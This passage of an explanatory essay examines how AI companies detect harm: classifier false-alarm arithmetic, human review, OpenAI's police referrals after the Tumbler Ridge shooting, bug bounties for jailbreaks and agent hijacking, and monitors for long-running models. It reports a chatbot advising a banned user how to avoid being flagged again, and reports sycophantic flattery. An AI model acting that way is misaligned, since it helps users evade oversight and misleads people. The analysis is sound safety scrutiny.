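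Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees instead of layers of filters. One such guarantee is differential privacy, which *SHIP* (2026) uses for insights of this kind. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what the company publishes:

chance of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

A smaller ε means more privacy, which is commonly achieved by adding random noise to each count. With ε at 0.1 and one conversation per person, the noise is about 10 on average, which makes little difference to a cluster of 20,000 but can hide a cluster of eight. Raising the minimum size of a cluster, as Anthropic plans to do in future studies, also hides small clusters. A new kind of harm usually begins as a small cluster, so both measures make it harder for outside researchers to notice it early. Anthropic's safety staff can still look at small clusters.

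People also read some conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies to real users, and that they sometimes see whole conversations. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. A person reading a whole conversation may notice something that no category covers. But these contractors' task is to improve replies, which is separate from reviewing conversations flagged as dangerous. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users know anyone reads them. If users did know, some would probably stop discussing the subjects that a safety team most needs to see.

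Companies can't monitor traffic they don't keep or have agreed not to inspect. The 2026 studies of Claude excluded business plans and all use through the programming interface, which other companies' products use to reach the model. By 2024, Anthropic had run Clio on some of that interface's traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from trusted organizations with which it had agreed to retain no data. If the homework helper ran on Claude under such an agreement, Anthropic's monitoring would never include the girl's conversation. Only the company that sells the helper could look for it, and a small firm may have nobody assigned to do that.

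## Can human reviewers keep up with flagged conversations?

After monitoring flags a conversation, someone has to decide what the flag means and how to respond. When a harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so reviewers may have to check far more conversations than actually involve the harm.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose a problem affects 1 in 10,000 users in a given week, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 120,000 would have the problem, and the classifier would catch 118,800 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 12 million other users, or about 101 for each affected user it catches.

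The same result follows from a formula that is useful for combining filters:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before the flag, the odds that a user has the problem are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies those odds by 99 (0.99 ÷ 0.01), giving odds of 1 to 101. The flag is strong evidence, but the problem is so rare that a flagged user still probably doesn't have it.

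A company can run a second filter over the flagged conversations, such as a larger model that would cost too much to run on everything. If this filter recognizes 90% of the real cases that reach it and lets through 5% of the false alarms, it improves the odds by another factor of 18, to about 1 real case for every 5.6 false alarms. The last row of the table assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged person and 35 hours a week on reviewing.

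| | First classifier only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged in a week | 12.1 million | 707,000 |
| Real cases among them | 118,800 | 106,920 |
| Real cases missed | 1,200 | 13,080 |
| Reviewers needed | 58,000 | 3,400 |

The second filter reduces the review work by 94%, but the company misses nearly eleven times as many people who have the problem. It also still needs 3,400 reviewers, which is a lot for one type of harm.

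The calculation also assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If a tenth of the false alarms are violent fiction that both filters wrongly flag, about 1.7 million false alarms get through instead of 600,000.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. This should catch more real cases, but it will usually raise more false alarms too, because moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

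A better classifier can cut false alarms without missing more harmful content. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced one that detects images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Reviewers therefore had about half as many images to check, and each was about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

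Threats of violence are harder to review because the text often lacks the evidence needed to judge them. A novelist, a frightened teenager and someone planning an attack could all write the same paragraph.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. It scans for warning signs with automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

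Trained staff then review each flagged account or conversation, along with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the offense merits a ban, OpenAI aims to immediately close all of the user's accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

Investigators look more closely at the small share of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. It doesn't disclose most bans, including those for violence, to anyone but the user.

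The procedure is different for people who may harm themselves. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring these cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. ChatGPT suggests a crisis line instead, and if a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress.

Neither of these accounts gives the number of flags, the number of reviewers, or how long a case waits, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers who handle threats to others are keeping up. In 2025 OpenAI called these reviewers "a small team". The hundreds of contractors whom Cox described do a different job. In the best-known failure, though, reviewers had seen the conversations in time.

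### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The victims were two members of the attacker's family, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Six were children, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Some reports count nine deaths, including the attacker's. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports 27 injured.

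OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026). The company banned the account, but its leaders decided against telling the police. OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, and its standard for reporting a user was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*.

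The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. Global News cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT gave advice on this account about how to avoid being flagged again.

OpenAI had named this type of harm, built a classifier for it, and caught the case, but it failed at the fourth step, acting on the warning. A ban enforces the company's rules, but it does little to protect the people a user might hurt, and it can leave the company unable to monitor that user.

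OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. On February 26 its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary (2026) explained that a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence might be imminent. According to the letter, under the new protocol OpenAI "would refer" the account it had banned in June 2025. That is easy to say once the outcome is known, but it is harder to show that the new criteria would distinguish this case from others that looked similar.

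O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, applying them to accounts the company had already banned might have flagged this one again. O'Leary doesn't mention such a check in the letter. Rechecking old cases would be much less work than screening a billion users, because reviewers have already narrowed the pool.

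Sam Altman apologized for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Evan Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out OpenAI's promises (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*).

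By September 2026 there were 37 lawsuits in California over the attack, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT was unsafe by design and that OpenAI could have prevented the killings by following its reviewers' advice. Other suits allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that politics or public relations had played any part, in a statement quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. On December 3 a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions, and the logs are due to become public on December 8. They may show what the reviewers saw when they made their decision.

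### Why not tell the police more often?

In the summer of 2025, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to review about ten cases and decide when to call the police. The company was then making about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's summary of another Wall Street Journal report. The investigators wanted to make many more, but the legal team argued for users' privacy, as Altman reportedly had too. The company also worried that officers arriving unannounced would distress young people and their families.

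In one of the cases, OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had repeatedly role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT, and employees know of no violence by that teenager since. Cases like the one in Texas are the reason for restraint in reporting users. A reviewer in 2025 would have had trouble telling from the conversations alone which users would go on to hurt someone.

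Future attackers are also much rarer than 1 user in 10,000. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's users would carry out a serious attack in a given year, and OpenAI's whole process found 90 of them while wrongly referring only 1 in 100,000 of the rest to the police. It would send the police to the homes of 12,000 people who posed no danger, or about 133 for each attacker it found.

Some users object to the scanning itself. After OpenAI mentioned police referrals in its August 2025 post, Al-Sibai covered the angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. People who fear a police visit may also stop confiding in ChatGPT, which then can't steer them toward help.

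Critics reply that the company should not be the one to strike this balance. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out that OpenAI wrote its own threshold, with little outside oversight, and that US law did not require it to report possible violence. The law does require platforms to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI makes those reports on a very different scale. It sent 126,597 to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The comparison with violence is a little unfair, because possessing the material is itself a crime, so reviewers don't have to predict what anyone will do.

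Another argument is that the company knows too little to decide alone. Chatbot use gives at most a partial picture of a person, as Mother Jones notes in an article on threat assessment, the work of judging whether someone is likely to turn violent. The police had previously dealt with the Tumbler Ridge attacker over mental health, but they didn't know about the ChatGPT conversations. Each side's information might have looked inconclusive alone but alarming when combined. I think this is the best argument for a lower threshold for referrals, at least where the police can check their own records before visiting someone. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

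OpenAI has moved a long way toward the critics' position. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, a rate of about 800 a year and at least 26 times the old rate. Those referrals still amount to only one for every six million weekly users. Even if every referral were a mistake, there would be far fewer unnecessary visits than the 12,000 in the example.

OpenAI says its referrals to law enforcement are helping to disrupt violent plots, but the evidence is thin. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It linked to two news stories instead. In one, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information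 to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could be important because they might show whether the man raised an idea himself or the chatbot suggested it.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans for violence, which would be one of the most useful figures. A policy of telling the police about every person banned for conversations like those of June 2025 looks sensible if there have been 50 of them and one went on to kill, but it is much harder to defend if there have been 50,000.

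### Too fast for a reviewer

Sometimes no reviewer could act in time. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A local television station's analysis of the chat logs and police timeline, cited by Mother Jones, found that less than three minutes passed between ChatGPT's last answer to the alleged attacker and the first shooting. In that time, someone would have had to notice the flag, read the conversation, work out where the user was and reach the police. Earlier conversations had contained warning signs that a reviewer might have caught, but on the day of the shooting the model's own reply was the only safeguard fast enough.

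OpenAI is adding restrictions that don't require human review. It announced on October 30, 2026, that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end a chat with a user who keeps talking about hurting someone. Users it believes are under 18 will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent, according to Rijo. These rules will also affect many harmless people, but a history student who gets a vaguer answer is harmed less than one who gets a police visit because of a false alarm.

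The rule for teenagers depends on another classifier, which estimates a user's age. The New Republic cites a March 2026 report that this system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. If that is still true, those minors would get the adult rules.

### An investigation that worked

OpenAI's investigators have had more success with organized deception. In August 2026 they described a campaign they had uncovered by looking into some AI-written social media posts (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

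Operators very likely based in Russia used a group of ChatGPT accounts to write posts for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. They wrote their prompts in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. Many of the posts promoted the "International Burke Institute", which presented itself as a group of experts based in Israel and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia.

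The investigators then checked 36 articles that the institute's website attributed to its experts. ChatGPT had not written the site's articles, and 34 of the 36 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings. Most of the campaign's posts had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

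This was an easier problem than predicting violence. The accounts worked together and left public traces that investigators could compare with the prompts. Nobody was in immediate danger, so the investigators could take their time, and anyone banned by mistake could appeal. The deception was also already under way, so the team had to recognize it rather than predict it.

The kinds of problems the team was set up to find also limited human review. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation while the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, it did not see how common disturbing conversations had become.

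The Russian case doesn't show how quickly the team usually works. The institute's website dates from February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's report, but the company has not disclosed when the operators began using ChatGPT or when its staff first noticed them.

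## What do users and outside researchers find?

Some of the failures described so far came to light because people outside the company complained. Users helped OpenAI recognize the flattery in its April 2025 update, but AI Dungeon's players took their early complaints to the game's maker rather than OpenAI. A complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can fix the problem, and each channel tends to attract a different kind of complaint.

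| Channel | Who tends to use it | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Users with an immediate reaction | Answers that are pleasant, annoying or obviously wrong |
| Report forms | Researchers, and users willing to write an explanation | Clear breaches of a written rule |
| Social media | Anyone with an account | Failures that are funny or shocking in a screenshot |
| Paid bug bounties | Security researchers | Repeatable attacks on a list of eligible flaws |
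| Independent tests | Charities, universities and journalists | Harms to the group the testers care about |
| Incident databases | Editors and volunteers who follow the news | Single events that reached the press |

Rating buttons collect the simplest information. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer but not why, and it may come from a fraudster whom the model refused to help.

### Why most harms go unreported

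To report a harm, people have to notice it and connect it with the AI system. The girl who asked the homework helper about painkillers didn't know the right dose, so she can't tell that the one it gave her is wrong. If she falls ill, her parents may blame a virus. Flattery is even harder to notice because it is pleasant, and users may well give it a thumbs-up. Someone who believes that the neighbors are spying on them has no reason to complain when a chatbot agrees.

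People who never used the system can't report harm through its feedback button, yet they were the victims in most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied. The principal in the racist deepfake had no conversation to rate, and such victims may never learn which program made the video.

AI companies don't seem to have published any estimate of the share of failures that users report. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, though this is her judgment, not a count.

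Medicine has better figures on underreporting. Many countries ask doctors and pharmacists to report suspected side effects of drugs, and researchers have compared the number of reports with the number of cases found by other means. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, which means there was about one report for every 17 cases.

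If users of the homework helper reported at that rate, the company would receive about one complaint every two days, even though the helper gives eight wrong answers a day. The true rate would probably be lower, since health professionals know what a side effect looks like, while pupils may not notice a wrong answer. The company also couldn't reliably estimate the number of wrong answers by multiplying its complaints by 17. The unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the drug studies, so one report could represent anywhere from about six to 50 cases.

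### Where a report can go

Someone who notices a flaw then has to find the right place to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including several incident databases and the systems run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and bodies that coordinate responses to security flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. The forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's security form, to 53, in one from MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that these channels existed.

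Long forms put people off, but short ones leave out facts the company needs. Claude comes in several versions, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside other companies' products. To fix a flaw, the developer needs to know which version the reporter used and where, but most forms collect only the model's name, which a parent complaining about the homework helper might not know.

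The same flaw often affects several companies' models. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who finds a flaw has to notify each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Many people who discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, post it on social media instead.

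Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and built a shared reporting system, FLARE-AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site does not accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the material even as evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing reporting systems gave guidance on this.

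The first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. The site then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive it. The reporter chooses which of them to send it to, or downloads the report without sending it.

FLARE-AI is only partly in use. Its makers released it on July 1, 2026, as a working demo that delivered reports to a few organizations. It connects to the platform of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, whose staff can review a report and have the affected companies notified. The researchers left the question of whether the system increases reporting for later studies. It should save time for people who already know they have found a flaw, but it does much less for users who haven't noticed one.

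### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, and an exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Companies also pay people who report safety flaws, but most of the programs are narrow. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty, mainly for problems with AI agents, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways around its bans and other account controls. One eligible flaw is an attack in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent, for example to make it reveal private information, but the attack must work at least half the time. The homework helper's errors on one dose question in 50 would be too rare to qualify, even if the category covered them.

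This program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private programs for jailbreaks that involve particular dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the program's test questions on biological safety. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need Anthropic's consent to describe even a jailbreak it has fixed. Secrecy is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but it also prevents researchers from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

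OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition makes sense because someone has to decide whether a claim is valid and whether a fix has worked. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific technical fix, from behavioral flaws, which include patterns that may harm users' well-being. Emotional reliance on a chatbot has no specific technical fix, so a researcher who spent three months documenting how a chatbot isolates lonely users might earn nothing. The bounty therefore mostly attracts people who are good at breaking systems, and OpenAI's red-teamers already include many of them.

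Paying for reports can also produce too many of them. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can submit, after AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws clogged its review process. The limit stopped an Italian startup from reporting a flaw that could have given attackers full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted the startup.

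### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders can also deliberately test for less visible harms. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, as a set of protections that it turns on for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated the tests after the launch and published the results on October 7 in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its staff ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

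The institute receives some of its money from the technology industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

For the mental health part, three psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts in advance and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource. The testers then checked whether ChatGPT's answers named a hotline, referred the user to a particular kind of professional, or pointed to general medical help. Before the launch, 77% of the answers to those 201 prompts did at least one of these, compared with 74% afterward. The institute's minimum standard for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

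The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six prompts, which could easily be due to chance. The share that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%, and the change varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
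| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

After the launch, most of the ChatGPT answers that didn't refer the teenager to a crisis resource still encouraged them to involve a trusted adult, which the institute didn't count as a referral. Of the answers to the 201 prompts, 94% gave this encouragement, up from 87% before the launch. Since 26% of the answers lacked a referral, at least 20 of those 26 percentage points were answers that recommended involving an adult. The reviewers also judged much of the advice clinically sound. But an adult is a poor substitute for a hotline when the adult at home is the problem, as in one of the institute's scenarios.

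The teen mode may not have caused every change. If the teen accounts received OpenAI's August update of GPT-5.6, which had done worse on self-harm in simulated conversations, the institute may have measured the effects of both the new model and the new settings. It acknowledges that it can't separate the two. It also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

A test of the model's answers alone would probably miss some of the most useful findings. When a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses they preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store. These requests came from the product around the model, and they also show that some of the ratings companies use to judge a new version must be odd.

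Other protections were easy to avoid. A parent can set hours during which ChatGPT tutors a pupil instead of doing the homework for them, but the pupil can turn this off by deleting one word from the message. Teenagers who register as adults may never receive the protections. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and some of the prompts said that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched to the teen mode.

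### The missing alerts

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child discusses suicide, self-harm or, since September, eating disorders. To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's, and played four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures starting in the first few exchanges. The parents' accounts received no alerts.

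The institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within the hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on the severity of what a teenager says.

OpenAI disputed this. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, a delay it has since added to its help pages. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). The company also suggested that a technical fault might have delayed messages (Engadget, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable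 risk*).

The institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. Before testing, it had asked OpenAI whether the teen features were fully launched, and OpenAI had confirmed that they were, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked for weeks, so the alerts are as consistent with the delay as with the institute's theory. The delay doesn't explain the missing alerts on accounts linked for more than three hours, though, and the institute doesn't say how many of those there were. A better test would link new accounts and wait a day before starting the conversations. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell why an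 alert was missing, because OpenAI's full-time staff review flagged conversations before a parent is alerted. The fault could lie with the classifier, a reviewer or the delivery of the message.

The delay is also a weakness in the product. A mother who linked her account to her son's one evening because she was frightened for him could not have known that the alerts would not work until later that night. The outside testers at least got the company to tell parents about the delay. The dispute about linking does not affect the referrals, which depended on what ChatGPT wrote to the teenager.

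The test, like other role play by adults, can't show how many real teenagers run into these problems. Only OpenAI could estimate that, and the institute has asked it to share data.

### When the law requires a report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to tell the authorities about serious failures that they learn of. The law presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

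California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is much narrower than the EU's. It covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover the Tumbler Ridge attack or any of the problems that the institute found in ChatGPT for Teens. A separate California measure, Adam's Law, will require chatbots to provide crisis referrals and parental alerts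 for minors from July 2027. It is named after a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's office, which must publish an anonymized summary every year from January 2027. So far, neither California nor the European Commission seems to have published a count of the incidents companies have reported.

Many experts think such rules would help. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would help. Fewer than 8% worked in industry, and the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well. The deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident,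 so a developer that hears about one harm in 17 has no duty to report the other 16.

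## When does releasing first and learning from use work?

Users can complain about a system only after they have it, and OpenAI treats discovering problems after release as part of its safety method. Under its policy of iterative deployment, the company releases a new system to larger and larger groups, watches what happens, and uses what it learns to protect the next group.

### The argument for learning from use

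OpenAI set out the argument in April 2023 in *Our approach to AI safety*. It wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that even extensive testing would not let it predict every use or abuse of its technology. It still supported testing, and had just spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer. But it also wanted to release systems gradually through its own services, so that it could watch for misuse, respond to what people did, and give society time to adjust.

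In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued that the right approach to release depends on how AI progresses. If AI went from a toy to something world-changing in a single leap, the best preparation would be to treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI took this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first withheld. But if AI improves step by step, developers can use each system to prepare for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

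In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) still defends iterative deployment, though not as OpenAI's only safety strategy. He calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to the policy. He also expects new models to behave less predictably, and gives this as a reason for releasing them step by step. It could equally be a reason for smaller steps, because the argument for learning from release depends on the next system resembling the current one. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

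The best example of the method working is an internal release at OpenAI. In 2026 the company let some employees use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behavior that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, instead of judging each one separately, and can pause the work.

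Staff then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and staff judged the cases the safeguards missed to be minor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. This is good evidence for small, closely watched trials but weaker evidence for a public release, because the users were employees and the company could stop the trial at any time.

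### The argument against

When a company learns from use, early users suffer harms that help it protect later ones. If the homework helper gives the girl with the headache an adult dose and she falls ill, her illness may lead to a fix for the pupils after her. She may have accepted the terms of service, but she did not agree to help the company find out whether its answers about medicine were safe. A volunteer in a drug trial, by contrast, hears about the risks first and can withdraw. Most victims in reported incidents never used the system, so they haven't accepted any terms of service.

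OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone affected by AI "should have a significant say" in its development, and that iterative deployment had helped bring people into the conversation. But most of them join it after release.

Defenders can reply that waiting also harms people, such as someone who would have had good advice from the system a year earlier. They can also say that more months in a laboratory only postpone a failure that can't show up there, but this argument doesn't apply to failures that laboratory tests could have caught. A test for flattery would have taken OpenAI little time or money, and could have found the problem before it reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025.

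OpenAI argued in 2022 that its approach had reduced several kinds of harm "compared to a more hands-off approach". That is a weak baseline, and OpenAI offered no evidence on how its approach compares with testing for longer and releasing to fewer people. It also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in 2026 and criticized this approach in an essay for The Atlantic that October. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to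 run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

OpenAI also claims to follow those industries. Its 2025 statement describes layers of defense borrowed from aerospace and nuclear power, so the dispute is largely about whether the layers are good enough in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people, which weakens the contrast with trial and error. Robinson's better argument is that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown, so the AI industry might not get to learn from it.

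Critics also disagree with OpenAI about the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 statement. He thought the statement favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. The wording has since softened slightly. An earlier version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called caution like that over GPT-2 "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, which made it sound like a mistake. The current version calls it "outsized" and connects it with "safety lessons".

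### How many people are harmed before the fix?

A little algebra shows when the policy is likely to work. Suppose a flaw would harm c people a day if everyone had the system, and the company releases it to a share s of them. The company learns about a fraction d of the cases, and its staff recognize the pattern after k known cases. Let L be the number of days lost to other delays: the time before each harm becomes visible, and the time needed to trace the cause and fix it. For staff to hear of k cases, k/d must happen, and s × c more happen on each day of delay. So

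cases before the fix = k/d + s × c × L

For the homework helper, each wrong dose counts as a case, so c is 8. If staff hear of one case in 17, as in the studies of drug side effects, and recognize the pattern after five reports, the first term is 5 × 17 = 85. The table compares two flaws that each take four days to fix, one that appears immediately and one that takes six months to appear.

| Total delay | Cases if 1% of pupils have the helper | Cases if all pupils have it |
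|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 85 | 117 |
| 184 days | 100 | 1,557 |

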